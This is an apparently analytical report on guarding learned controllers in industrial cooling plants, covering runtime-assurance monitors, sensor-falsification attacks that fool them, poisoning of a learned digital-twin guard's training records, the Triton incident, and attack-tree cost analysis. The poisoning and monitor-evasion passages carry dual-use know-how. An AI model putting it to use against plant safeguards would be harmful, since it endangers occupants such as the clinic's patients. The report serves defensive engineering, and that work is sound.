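Placing a guard between the controller and the equipment is attractive because the alternatives are poor. Proofs still cover only small networks, and Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, cite an estimate that conventional testing of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours. As Al-Eryani (2026) explains in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, engineers verify the guard and a simple backup controller, both small and predictable, but not the learned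 policy. Al-Eryani considers this close to the only workable approach for fast control loops, and also proves that it can fail when an attacker falsifies the guard's measurements.

The claim holds only if someone has written a limit for every serious harm, the guard's measurements are correct, the backup acts in time, and nobody can tamper with the guard.

### One dangerous setpoint

Suppose one chiller cools the building with the clinic, where the supply water must not exceed 45°F. The chiller's own sensor is accurate and its setpoint is 44°F. Someone has cooled the housing of the master sensor on the common pipe, so it reads 2°F low. The learned controller receives a reading of 42°F and raises the setpoint to 47°F. The master sensor will then read 45°F, but the clinic's water will be at 47°F, two degrees above the limit.

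A range limit blocks any command outside fixed bounds. BCOOLER's range for this setpoint was 40 to 52°F, so 47°F would pass. Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI in industrial plants, recommends that the control system reject values outside the equipment's limits, just as it checks what operators type in, and flag values outside the normal operating range, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). If setpoints here normally stay between 42 and 45°F, the system would flag 47°F. The owner could also block the command by lowering the upper limit to 45°F, but that would waste some energy at a chiller like the one BCOOLER set to 47°F to correct for a sensor that read high.

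Hoffman also recommends a rate limit, which caps how far a command can move in one step:

$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le r$$

A change too fast for the process can itself cause a shutdown. With the rate limit $r$ at 1°F per five-minute step, the setpoint would move to 45, 46 and then 47°F, reaching 47°F ten minutes later than it would without the limit. The delay gives other checks time to work, but it doesn't prevent the harm. The guards' own corrections should be exempt from the limit, or the return to 44°F would be just as slow.

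A consistency check compares sensors that should agree. Here it would raise an alarm before the setpoint changed, because the gap between the chiller's sensor and the master sensor would jump from zero to 2°F. The check can't identify which sensor is wrong, so the cautious response is to act on the warmer reading. Engineers should measure the normal gap at calibration and keep that value fixed. If software updated it every night, an attacker could widen it slowly without setting off the alarm.

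Run-time assurance monitors the plant and replaces the learned controller's commands when the plant approaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a switching design, which hands control to a backup, from a filtering design, which changes the command as little as possible. A latched design stays with the backup until the plant meets set criteria, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the controller wants, a filter sends

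$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot T \le k\,(45 - T)$$

when the limit concerns the water temperature $T$. The condition on $\dot T$, the rate of warming, becomes stricter as the water approaches 45°F. With $k = 0.1$ per minute, the water may warm by 0.2°F a minute at 43°F, by 0.1°F a minute at 44°F, and not at all at 45°F. A filter needs a model of how each command affects the temperature, which BCOOLER's plants lacked, so switching to the old rules would suit them better.

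The switch must happen early enough for the backup to work. If the water warms by at most $v$ degrees a minute, the old rules need $d$ minutes to stop the warming, and the sensor may read up to $e$ degrees low, the monitor must switch at a reading no higher than

$$45 - vd - e$$

With $v = 0.05$, $d = 10$ and an accurate sensor, the trigger is 44.5°F. If the monitor relied on the cooled master sensor, it would switch when the water was actually at 46.5°F, and the clinic would still get water at 47°F. Allowing for a 2°F error lowers the trigger to 42.5°F. The plant normally runs warmer than that, so it would use the old rules nearly all the time and the learned controller would save almost nothing.

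Human approval might not help either. The operator's screen would show a master reading within the limit and a forecast of lower energy use, so a sensible operator would probably approve 47°F. Hoffman requires sign-off only for safety-related changes, so someone must first define them, for example as any setpoint above 45°F.

The last guard is an independent safety instrumented system. At a gas plant it would shut the process down, but stopping the chiller would make the clinic's water even warmer. The chiller's built-in protection wouldn't react, because water at 47°F doesn't endanger the compressor. An independent safeguard for the clinic would need its own thermometer and something safe to turn on, such as a small standby chiller.

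### Guards around a neural network in flight

Hobbs and colleagues published the first STPA of a neural-network controller with run-time assurance. They analysed a hypothetical flight test in which the network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A filter corrects any command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of the test area. A separate monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if quantities such as airspeed leave a restricted range. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

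Many of the resulting requirements concern the guards. The filter must not overstress the airframe or injure the pilot when it manoeuvres to avoid a collision, and it must intervene only when necessary. If it fails, it must send an error signal that automatically gives the pilot control. The analysis also showed that someone has to check the starting position, because the filter can't rescue an aircraft that begins too close to a boundary. A cooling plant needs a similar check before the learned controller takes over, to confirm that the water is cold enough for the plant to recover under the old rules if it has to.

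In this design, the network, the filter, the monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports, so one false position could mislead all of them. The pilot can check the reports against the view from the cockpit, since the test takes place only by day and in clear weather. A plant operator working from a screen has no such second source.

Hobbs and colleagues assumed that nobody would interfere with the flight, although their list of scenarios includes a malicious person gaining control of the aircraft. They did the analysis before any flight and left the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to be set later. The analysis is therefore good evidence of what a guard needs, but not of how well this one would work.

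### What the joint guidance asks for

Voluntary guidance issued in December 2025 by CISA, Australia's ASD and their partner agencies recommends several of these guards in more general terms. It advises plants to push data out of the operational network to AI systems, so that those systems have no standing access to it. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for when it does. Owners should also limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false answers.

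Pushing data out works well for a program that predicts when a pump will fail. A controller like BCOOLER also has to send setpoints back, and the guidance gives little detail on how to do this without creating the inbound route it warns against. The owner could run the trained networks inside the building and send out only the training data, but a new model file would still have to come in every night.

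CISA's advice on human involvement allows intervention points, such as a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor, that bring in a person only when something looks unusual. CISA also warns that trouble with an active controller can escalate before operators notice, so these points have to come early.

The advice on language models covers only safety decisions, so it would still allow a model to choose ordinary setpoints. But 47°F is ordinary for some chillers and dangerous for the clinic. An owner who lets a language model choose setpoints therefore needs a separate guard to decide which ones affect safety.

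### Harm within the permitted limits

A guard enforces only the limits that somebody wrote. Hobbs and colleagues deliberately left some harms out of their filter. For example, an aircraft that crosses the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly may be unharmed, but one that lingers there suffers wear and may lose control. The team treated such conditions as "soft" constraints, planned to use them in training the network, and required that the pilot know the filter doesn't enforce them.

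In a cooling plant, the equivalents are wasted energy and worn machinery. A setpoint that moves from 42 to 45°F and back, one degree every five minutes, satisfies both the range limit and the rate limit but reverses direction 96 times a day. The owner could cap the number of reversals, but someone would first have to think of that limit. Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise argue that shields, which are guards that override unsafe actions, work for known hazards but struggle with behaviour that the designers did not anticipate.

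Knowing a controller's internals helps an analyst decide what to look for first. BCOOLER's reward counted electricity but not equipment wear, so reading the reward would give an analyst a reason to look for wear early.

Commands that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer. An intruder switched the gas cooler and receiver valves to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's credentials. A range limit on each valve would probably not have blocked the valve commands, because open is a normal position for a valve.

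BCOOLER's commands could also cause problems in combination, even when each is within its limits. For example, very cold chilled water and warm condenser water can together make a compressor surge under a light load. A guard could limit the difference between the two temperatures, but twelve commands make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and someone who knows chillers would have to work out which of them need a limit.

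### When the guard uses the same false reading

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, warns that a filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted data. Al-Eryani calculates how much reliable measurement a filter needs to avoid this in a mobile phone network, where a learned policy adjusts the radio equipment and many measurements come from handsets that an attacker might own. The same reasoning applies to sensors such as thermometers.

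Suppose an attacker can falsify any $q$ measurements, and the guard intervenes only when the plant nears its limit. Al-Eryani proves that, with noise-free measurements, the guard can guarantee safety only if the quantity it protects can still be calculated after any $2q$ measurements are removed. For example, when $q = 1$, two thermometers in the same pipe are not enough, because if they read 45 and 47°F, either reading could be the true one. Three thermometers meet the condition, since removing any two leaves one that gives the temperature, and the majority reading is right.

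With only two thermometers, a safe plant and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, so a better model or a faster computer wouldn't help. The guard must risk either missing a danger or intervening unnecessarily. Al-Eryani shows that the best policy is to consider every state that fits the readings and act on the worst, here 47°F. *GUARDIAN* (2026) takes a related approach, with a filter that allows for uncertainty about the plant's true state when someone attacks its sensing.

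Acting on the worst case keeps the water cold, but anyone who can raise one thermometer's reading can then force the plant back to its old rules, or stop production if the plant has no dependable fallback.

Sensors that an attacker can't influence help most. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted counters raised the number of falsified measurements the guard could tolerate from two to six, the total number of untrusted measurements. An error of less than 1% in the model of the plant can change such numbers threefold. Still, the result suggests that the clinic would benefit more from one thermometer in a locked housing with its own wire than from several more on the shared network.

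### Approval by habit and lost skills

If an operator had to approve BCOOLER's setpoints every five minutes, they would make some 2,000 decisions a week. Nearly all the commands would be harmless, and few people would keep checking each one carefully. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators further and that relying on AI can erode the skills they need to run equipment by hand. It suggests that staff practise checking an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. In the clinic example, a portable thermometer would have revealed the false reading in a minute or so.

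Manual control is a useful fallback only if staff can still operate the plant by hand. In the SANS survey of industrial security, every security leader who answered expected their plant to keep running if intruders took complete control of the office network, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time, according to Help Net Security. The people who would operate those controls were much less sure. Leaders said their exercises required IT security staff to take part in 83% of cases, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%. The sample of leaders was small, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap. SANS recommends testing the plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

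### Triton and attacks on the guard

Attackers can also target the system that enforces the limits. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the engineering workstation for its safety instrumented system. From there they installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers. The malware would have let them change the safety logic while the plant was running. The attack went wrong when the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. The plant's owner called in specialists to find out why, and they found the malware. The controllers had a physical key switch to block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

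The incident involved no learned controller, but it shows that separate sensors and logic are not enough if an intruder can reach the safety system over a network. The usual remedies are to isolate that network, keep the key in the position that blocks changes, and require someone to be physically present when engineers alter the logic.

BCOOLER's outer checks were less independent than a safety instrumented system because they ran in the building management system, which also received the setpoints. An account with too many permissions there could send a setpoint and relax the check on it. In the flight test, the crew can turn off the filter or adjust its settings while airborne. This is convenient for an experiment, but a plant would have to protect such filter controls at least as well as it protects the controller.

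A learned controller could also make such an attack easier to complete. With a conventional controller, an intruder who disables a limit usually still has to push the process into danger. A learned controller that minimises energy use may do this without further action by the intruder, if the disabled limit was all that kept it from a harmful setting that uses less energy. A team therefore has to know what the controller optimises to judge how urgent the threat is.

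### Guards that are themselves learned

Designers sometimes train the guard as well, because writing limits by hand takes a lot of work. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned guard for a water-treatment plant. The system changes the network addresses of the plant's equipment every few minutes to make the network harder for an intruder to map, but a badly timed change can delay a command and disturb the process. A neural network, which the paper calls a digital twin, is therefore trained on the historian's records to forecast how each change would affect tank levels and acidity. The system refuses any change whose forecast comes too close to an alarm limit. This guard vetoes address changes, but a learned guard could veto setpoints in the same way.

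In 50 simulated half-hour runs with the guard in place, the plant never left its safe range. Without the guard, it left that range eight times. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues note that no violations in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8% per run. With 48 half-hours in a day, that could mean nearly three violations a day, so operators would want thousands of runs before relying on the guard.

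They also tested the guard against poisoning. They assumed that an attacker could falsify up to 10% of the historian records used to retrain the twin, but could not alter the trained model file, which a security chip checks at start-up. For BCOOLER, 10% of the first month's records would be about three days of data. The poisoned twin approved a harmful change in 78.5% of trials. Adding an independent check reduced this to 12.1%. (They report 100 trials per attack, which should give whole percentages, so it is unclear how they calculated these figures.)

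The independent check involves no learning. It calculates whether the water in a tank is accounted for:

$$r = \left|\frac{dV}{dt} - q_{\text{in}} + q_{\text{out}}\right|$$

Here $V$ is the volume in the tank, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If the twin agrees with the sensors but $r$ exceeds 0.35 cubic metres an hour, the system flags the readings as falsified and the twin as having learned from them. The threshold is about 14% of the normal inflow, so the check misses smaller discrepancies. It also misses an attack by someone who knows the equation and alters the readings and the command records together, which Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

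A learned guard on a cooling plant would probably train on data from the same historian as the controller, so one set of false records could shift both in the same direction. Neither the security chip nor a digital signature on the model file would detect this. The heat balance could serve the same purpose for the cooling plant as the tank equation does here, provided that its coefficients are not fitted to the same records.

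Learned guards also go out of date. When the twin's model of a pump was wrong by 10%, one violation occurred in 50 runs, and when pump and valve errors were combined, five occurred. The guard also refused more address changes, so the system detected 78% of the intruder's probes instead of 94%. An operator who monitored only the water would see little sign that the network had become easier to map.

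Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues concede that they never compared the twin with a simple threshold. An address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while the tanks take minutes to respond, so a rule that allows changes only when the levels are near their setpoints might work as well as the twin. Engineers could write the rule in a few lines and check it by reading it.

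## What attacks and defences cost

Choosing a defence is easy when a simple threshold does the job of a neural network, but most choices are harder, and no owner can pay for every defence. STRIDE gave 74 threats for the cooling plant, and BCOOLER's twelve commands alone needed at least 48 entries in the table of unsafe control actions. An owner who can afford two or three improvements this year has to decide which threats to deal with first.

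### Likelihood without a record of incidents

Analysts usually rank threats by multiplying the likelihood of each one by its impact. If a pump fails once in ten years and each failure costs $50,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, and the owner can compare that with the price of a spare. This works because manufacturers and insurers have records of thousands of pumps.

Nobody has a record of attacks on learned controllers that is good enough to estimate how often they happen. Suppose a group of similar plants has run these controllers for a total of 200 plant-years without a known attack. If the true rate were 1.5% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no attacks, so the record doesn't rule that rate out. If each attack caused a loss of $10 million, the expected loss per plant could be anything from almost nothing to $150,000 a year. That range is too wide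 to show whether a defence costing $50,000 a year is worth buying, and unnoticed attacks would make it wider.

Many teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. But if a team can't tell whether an attack's likelihood is a 1 or a 4, an attack with an impact of 5 could score anything from 5 to 20 out of 25. Multiplying also gives a weekly nuisance and a once-in-a-century disaster the same score of 5. And an attacker who finds one route blocked may try another, so their behaviour isn't fixed the way a pump's failure rate is.

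Breaking an attack into smaller steps makes the shortage of data worse. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) reports from work on cash machines that companies can often find out how common card skimming is, but not how common one particular skimming technique is. Analysts had generally assumed that small, concrete steps were easier to put numbers on.

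The team can instead estimate the resources each attack would require. An engineer who has never seen an attack on a chiller can still judge roughly how much time, equipment and specialist knowledge one would take. The team still has to consider what resources an attacker might commit, but it can postpone that judgement by calculating the results for every level of resources.

### Attack trees and the most damaging attack

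The security specialist Bruce Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the intermediate results that lead to it below, and the basic steps the attacker can take at the bottom. An OR node needs only one of the items below it, and an AND node needs all of them.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, give every basic step a cost and every node, including the intermediate ones, a damage value. The total cost and damage of an attack $x$ are

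$$\hat c(x)=\sum_{v\in B}x_v\,c(v),\qquad \hat d(x)=\sum_{v\in N}S(x,v)\,d(v)$$

Here $B$ is the set of basic steps and $N$ is the set of all nodes. The variable $x_v$ is 1 if the attacker takes step $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $S(x,v)$ is 1 if the attack reaches node $v$. The total damage is the sum of the damage values at every node the attack reaches, so an attack can do harm without reaching the top. Most earlier methods ignored this harm.

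The cost-damage problem is to find the greatest damage an attacker can do within a budget $U$:

$$\max_x\ \hat d(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(x)\le U$$

Finding the most damaging attack for every budget gives the cost-damage Pareto front, the list of attacks for which no other attack does at least as much damage for the same money or less.

### An invented example

This example uses invented figures in arbitrary units. It describes a cooling plant with a learned controller, two temperature sensors, and a cut-out, a device that stops a chiller before it damages itself.

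| Node | What it needs | Cost to the attacker | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the historian | Basic step | 20 | 0 |
| Falsify sensor 1 | Basic step | 30 | 0 |
| Falsify sensor 2 | Basic step | 25 | 0 |
| Disable the cut-out | Basic step | 60 | 0 |
| Energy waste | The historian or sensor 1 | – | 10 |
| Loss of cooling | Both sensors | – | 60 more |
| Equipment damage | Loss of cooling and the cut-out | – | 200 more |

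Four steps allow 16 combinations, counting the one in which the attacker does nothing. Only three of the other 15 are on the front:

| Attack | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the historian | 20 | 10 |
| Falsify both sensors | 55 | 70 |
| Falsify both sensors and disable the cut-out | 115 | 270 |

Falsifying both sensors does 70 units of damage, because falsifying sensor 1 both wastes energy and helps to stop the cooling. Falsifying sensor 1 alone is not on the front, because altering the historian does the same 10 units of damage at a lower cost. Altering the historian as well as falsifying both sensors costs 75 and does no more damage than falsifying the sensors alone.

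Every attack that does more than 10 units of damage requires falsifying sensor 2. Scoring each step separately would have ranked this step near the bottom, because falsifying sensor 2 alone does no damage. The historian is the cheapest target, but an attacker with 55 to spend has a better option.

These results assume that every step succeeds. If each step worked only half the time, independently of the others, the expected damage of the largest attack would be

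$$0.5\times10+0.25\times60+0.125\times200=45$$

instead of 270. The attacker would then have a reason to pay for alternatives. Altering the historian too would raise the cost from 115 to 135 and the expected damage from 45 to 47.5.

### Finding the front in a larger diagram

Each extra step doubles the number of possible attacks, so 22 steps allow about four million. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga prove that deciding whether an attack within a given budget can do a given amount of damage is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof builds on the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The result holds even for diagrams in which no two nodes share a step.

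For those simpler diagrams, the paper gives a bottom-up method that is usually fast. It starts at the basic steps and works upwards, and at each node it discards the attacks that can't be part of an optimal one. The method records whether each attack reaches the node, as well as its cost and damage, so that it can keep a more expensive attack that does. If it compared only cost and damage, it would discard too much. For example, falsifying sensor 2 would look worse than doing nothing, because it costs 25 and does no damage on its own. On a published diagram of attacks on sensors that track giant pandas, with 22 steps, checking every attack took 34 hours and the bottom-up method took 0.044 seconds. The method is still slow in the worst case, because the front can contain every possible attack.

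The bottom-up method doesn't work for the invented plant, where sensor 1 contributes to both energy waste and loss of cooling. The method would treat it as two sensors and charge the attacker twice for falsifying it. For diagrams with shared steps, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga use integer linear programming, an optimisation technique for problems whose unknowns are whole numbers. Let $h$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $k$ be 1 if the attacker takes the steps against the historian, the sensors and the cut-out, and let $E$, $L$ and $D$ be 1 if the attack causes energy waste, loss of cooling and equipment damage. The problem is then

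$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & 10E+60L+200D\\ \text{subject to}\quad & 20h+30s_1+25s_2+60k\le U\\ & E\le h+s_1,\quad L\le s_1,\quad L\le s_2,\quad D\le L,\quad D\le k\end{aligned}$$

Standard software solves problems of this kind well, and it needed 0.44 seconds for the panda diagram. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga have no efficient method yet for diagrams that combine shared steps with steps that may fail. That combination is probably the most realistic case for a plant.

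### Two defences and two attackers

Suppose the owner of the invented plant is considering two defences. One is a hard-wired cut-out, which nobody can switch off over the network. It raises the cost of disabling the cut-out from 60 to 300. The other replaces sensor 2 with a different type of sensor, so an attacker has to learn how to deceive two devices. It raises the cost of falsifying sensor 2 from 25 to 90. The table gives the greatest damage an attacker can do.

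| Attacker's budget | No new defence | Different second sensor | Hard-wired cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 115 | 270 | 10 | 70 |
| 150 | 270 | 70 | 70 |
| 200 | 270 | 270 | 70 |
| 400 | 270 | 270 | 270 |

Against an attacker with a budget of 115, the new sensor is the better defence because falsifying both sensors now costs 120. Against an attacker with a budget of 200, the sensor achieves nothing because the whole attack costs 180, while the cut-out limits the damage to 70. The owner therefore can't rank the two defences without some idea of who might attack. An owner who has set IEC 62443 security levels, which classify attackers by capability, could use them as a rough guide to attackers' budgets.

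### Putting a price on both sides

An attack-defence tree adds the defender's measures to an attack tree. Each measure blocks an attack step or an intermediate result, and the attacker may have further steps that defeat it. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) assign costs to both sides. They assume that the defender chooses first and that the attacker sees the defences and picks the cheapest attack that still works. The resulting Pareto front shows how much the defender must spend to raise the attacker's lowest cost to a given level.

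In one small example, an attacker can succeed in two ways, at a cost of 5 or 10. Blocking the cheaper attack costs the defender 4, and blocking the other costs 8. Buying only the more expensive defence wastes the money, because the attacker can still succeed for 5. Spending 4 on the cheaper defence raises the attacker's cost to 10, and spending 12 on both blocks both attacks.

For the invented plant, suppose the different sensor costs the owner 10 and the hard-wired cut-out 40.

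| The owner buys | Price | Lowest cost of stopping the cooling | Lowest cost of damaging equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 55 | 115 |
| Different second sensor | 10 | 120 | 180 |
| Hard-wired cut-out | 40 | 55 | 355 |
| Both | 50 | 120 | 420 |

All four options are on the front for equipment damage. Only the first two are on it for loss of cooling, because the cut-out protects the chiller but not the supply of cold water. The owner of a building with a clinic might therefore buy the sensor first, even if equipment damage costs more to repair.

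Copae and colleagues' main case is the theft of money from a bank account. The thief's lowest cost is 80 with no defences, 90 when the defender spends 20, and 140 when the defender spends 50. One step, phishing, contributes to two intermediate results. Copae and colleagues also simplified the diagram by treating phishing as two separate steps, which raised the thief's cost to 90 with no defences and to 165 when the defender spends 50. This double counting made the account look safer than it was. In the simplified version, no option on the front included strong passwords.

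They acknowledge that the case leaves out uncertain costs, systems that change over time, and limits on what an organisation can do. Their measure also covers one goal at a time, so an owner who cares about partial damage has to repeat the analysis for each kind of loss, as in the table above.

### Choosing defences for a utility

Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria (2022), in *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, applied similar ideas to the industrial control system of a medium-sized utility. Their program, CySecTool, uses a graph in which each point is a level of access and each link is a way for the attacker to gain more, with a probability of success. A defence multiplies the probability of each link it protects by a number between 0 and 1. The program then looks for the set of defences $P$ that minimises the probability of the attacker's most promising path:

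$$\min_{P:\ \mathrm{cost}(P)\le U}\ \ \max_{\text{paths }w}\ \ \prod_{e\in w}p_e\,r_e(P)$$

Here $U$ is the defender's budget, $p_e$ is the original probability for link $e$, and $r_e(P)$ is the reduction due to the chosen defences.

Each defence has a direct cost in money and an indirect cost in inconvenience. New PLC equipment has a direct cost of 100 and an indirect cost of zero, because staff won't notice the change. Removing staff permissions has a direct cost of 1 and an indirect cost of 40. The table shows five of the resulting sets of defences.

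| Set of defences | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Probability of the likeliest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Low cost | 269 | 898 | 0.05 |
| Medium cost | 1,124 | 1,230 | 0.025 |
| High cost | 1,505 | 1,868 | 0.01 |
| Everything | 2,042 | 2,028 | 0.005 |

The first 269 units reduce the probability by about four fifths, and halving what remains takes another 855. But the low-cost set has a low direct cost mainly because it inconveniences staff instead. For example, it stops them from controlling the plant remotely and requires a physical key to log in. The optimisation limited the direct cost but not the indirect cost. If a plant ignores this inconvenience, its operators may share keys or leave screens logged in, which would make the real probability higher than the calculated one.

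The inputs are less reliable than the optimisation itself. Buczkowski and colleagues estimated an attacker's chance of success with each technique by counting the examples of its use in ATT&CK for industrial systems and dividing by ten. Malicious email attachments, with nine examples, got 90%, and breaking in through the historian, with one, got 10%. These counts reflect what investigators have recorded at other sites and don't show whether a technique would work at this utility. Nobody has publicly recorded an attacker poisoning a learned controller's training data, so the same rule would give that attack a probability of zero, and the optimisation would never allocate money to prevent it.

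The figures for how well defences work are analysts' opinions on a four-point scale. They are too rough to separate two sets of defences that Buczkowski and colleagues compare, whose probabilities are 0.05059 and 0.05057. The overall pattern of cheap early improvements and expensive later ones is easier to believe. Buczkowski and colleagues call for further work comparing the program's choices with those of practitioners.

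### What protection costs to run

A defence also uses resources for as long as it runs. In *A Security Cost Modelling Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivkić, Sailer and colleagues (2021) argue that research on the economics of security has counted the price of protection and the damage from attacks but neglected this continuing use of resources. Encrypting a message, for example, takes processing time whenever a device sends one. Their framework measures the tasks that do a system's job separately from the tasks that protect it. It then converts the measurements into a single cost unit and adds them up, so that designers can compare versions of a system. They demonstrated it on two versions of a temperature controller.

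Checking signatures usually adds little overhead for a supervisory controller. If checking one reading takes 10 milliseconds, checking all 50 of BCOOLER's readings takes half a second of the minute it had for each decision. In a PLC that repeats its cycle every 10 milliseconds, a single check would use up the whole cycle. Measuring delay and energy use in a common unit can hide this difference, because saving energy elsewhere doesn't compensate for a command that arrives too late.

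A learned controller also adds running costs, which are probably larger. Suppose a plant spends $1 million a year on electricity and its learned controller saves 9%, or $90,000. If the monitors raise two false alarms a week and each one returns the plant to its old rules for a day, the plant loses two sevenths of the saving, about $26,000. If the operators run the plant by hand one day a month to keep their skills, the plant loses another $3,000 of the saving, plus the cost of their time. That leaves about $61,000 for extra sensors, reviewing new models and investigating alarms. An engineer who spent half of each week on these tasks could use up most of it.

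If the team discovers that someone has been altering records for a month and can't tell which ones, it has to discard the whole month's data, or about 10,000 examples for a controller like BCOOLER. Retraining the networks takes only computer time, but the examples come from running the real plant, so replacing them takes another month. A plant with a good simulator would recover faster, though it has to pay to keep the simulator accurate.

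If the extra protection that the learned controller needs costs more than the $90,000 a year it saves, the owner would do better to go back to the old rules. Trustworthy sensors and a working cut-out don't count as extra, because a conventional controller needs them too.

### How wrong the estimates can be

According to *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024), accurate input values are a key bottleneck for all such calculations. The paper replaces each exact cost with a range of values, some more plausible than others, and calculates the range of results. *QuADTool* (2024) presents a program that does something similar for attack-defence trees, showing how uncertainty in the inputs affects the answer. On trees of average size, this takes little more computing than a calculation with exact values.

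To test the advice for the invented plant, suppose every cost to the attacker could be up to a third lower or higher than estimated. With the different sensor, stopping the cooling then costs between 80 and 160, so an attacker with 115 may or may not be able to afford it, and the damage is limited to either 10 or 70. The hard-wired cut-out limits it to 70 in either case, so the sensor is at least as good against this attacker but may be no better. Against an attacker with 200, the cut-out always limits the damage to 70, because the full attack costs at least 237. With the different sensor, the full attack costs between 120 and 240, so the damage could be 70 or 270. The advice to buy the cut-out against the richer attacker therefore still holds with errors of this size.

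A small error can still remove the sensor's advantage. If falsifying the new sensor costs 85 rather than 90, an attacker with a budget of 115 can afford to falsify both sensors, and the two defences tie at 70. An owner who saw only the original table would not know that the recommendation depended on a five-unit difference in this cost.

Engineers often know things that don't fit in the table of basic steps. Buldas and colleagues' method lets them enter a known value for an intermediate result, or a relation such as "disabling the cut-out takes more effort than falsifying a sensor", and then finds values for the remaining nodes that are consistent with everything entered. If hired testers had needed 80 units of effort to stop the cooling at a similar plant, that would contradict the estimates of 30 and 25 for the two sensors. The method can identify the smallest set of conflicting statements,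 so the team knows what to check first. The estimates can still be wrong even if they agree with each other.

### When attacks get cheaper

A correct estimate of the money and time an attack takes can be wrong a year later, and AI is now changing both. In 2026 the security company Forescout spent about $536 on model use and 8.5 hours on the final stage of an AI-assisted attack on a test controller. An expert helped extensively, and Forescout concedes that the expert might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that, in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, AI models took just over 16 minutes in one run to get from a plant network's perimeter to its control zone, with people approving every physical action.

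Neither figure applies directly to an attack step in a real plant. The $536 leaves out the expert's pay, and a laboratory has no night-shift staff who might notice something odd. Together the figures suggest that the time an attack step takes is falling faster than the money it requires, at least for now. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga point out that an analyst can measure cost in time, and the cost-damage front then shows how much damage an attacker could do before the defenders respond. BCOOLER makes about three decisions in sixteen minutes, so a defence that relies on someone reading the alarm log each morning would come too late.

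In the invented plant, the effect of cheaper attacks depends on which steps become cheaper. If AI cut the cost of every attack step done over the network by 90%, the steps against the historian, the sensors and the ordinary cut-out would all become cheaper. Disabling the hard-wired cut-out would still cost 300, because someone has to go to the plant room.

| Attackers' costs | Budget | Damage with the different sensor | Damage with the hard-wired cut-out |
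|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 115 | 10 | 70 |
| Original | 200 | 270 | 70 |
| Network steps at a tenth | 115 | 270 | 70 |
| Network steps at a tenth | 200 | 270 | 70 |

The full attack now costs 18 with the different sensor and 305.5 with the hard-wired cut-out. The sensor was the better choice against an attacker with a budget of 115 because it made the attacker learn about a second device, but AI models can supply that expertise. A defence keeps its value if someone must be physically present to defeat it, so a physically isolated sensor of the same type might be a better purchase than a different type on the shared network.

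Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, propose a simple way to score how easily an attacker could use AI to exploit a weakness. The analyst scores each stage of an attack 0 if a ready-made AI tool exists, 1 if there are data to train one, 2 if the attacker could generate such data automatically, and 3 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the stage scores. They say the method still needs empirical testing. Two features also make it hard to use for a plant. Taking the lowest score ignores AND nodes, where the attacker must complete every step, and an easy way to falsify a sensor does not help the attacker defeat a hard-wired cut-out. The scale also assumes that an attacker without a suitable tool has to train one. General-purpose models can now do many of these tasks without special training, so most steps that take place over a network would score 0 and the scale would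 not distinguish between them.

Cheaper AI also helps defenders, for example by reviewing records and configuration files. But *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the most capable models are becoming expensive to run. Defenders may not be able to afford them for everything they have to protect, while an attacker needs to pay only for one target. This is a serious concern for a company with hundreds of sites. A single cooling plant has only three data stores, thirteen data flows and a few dozen sensors. Its owner could probably afford to have a model examine all of them every night, but would still have to pay someone to act on what it found.
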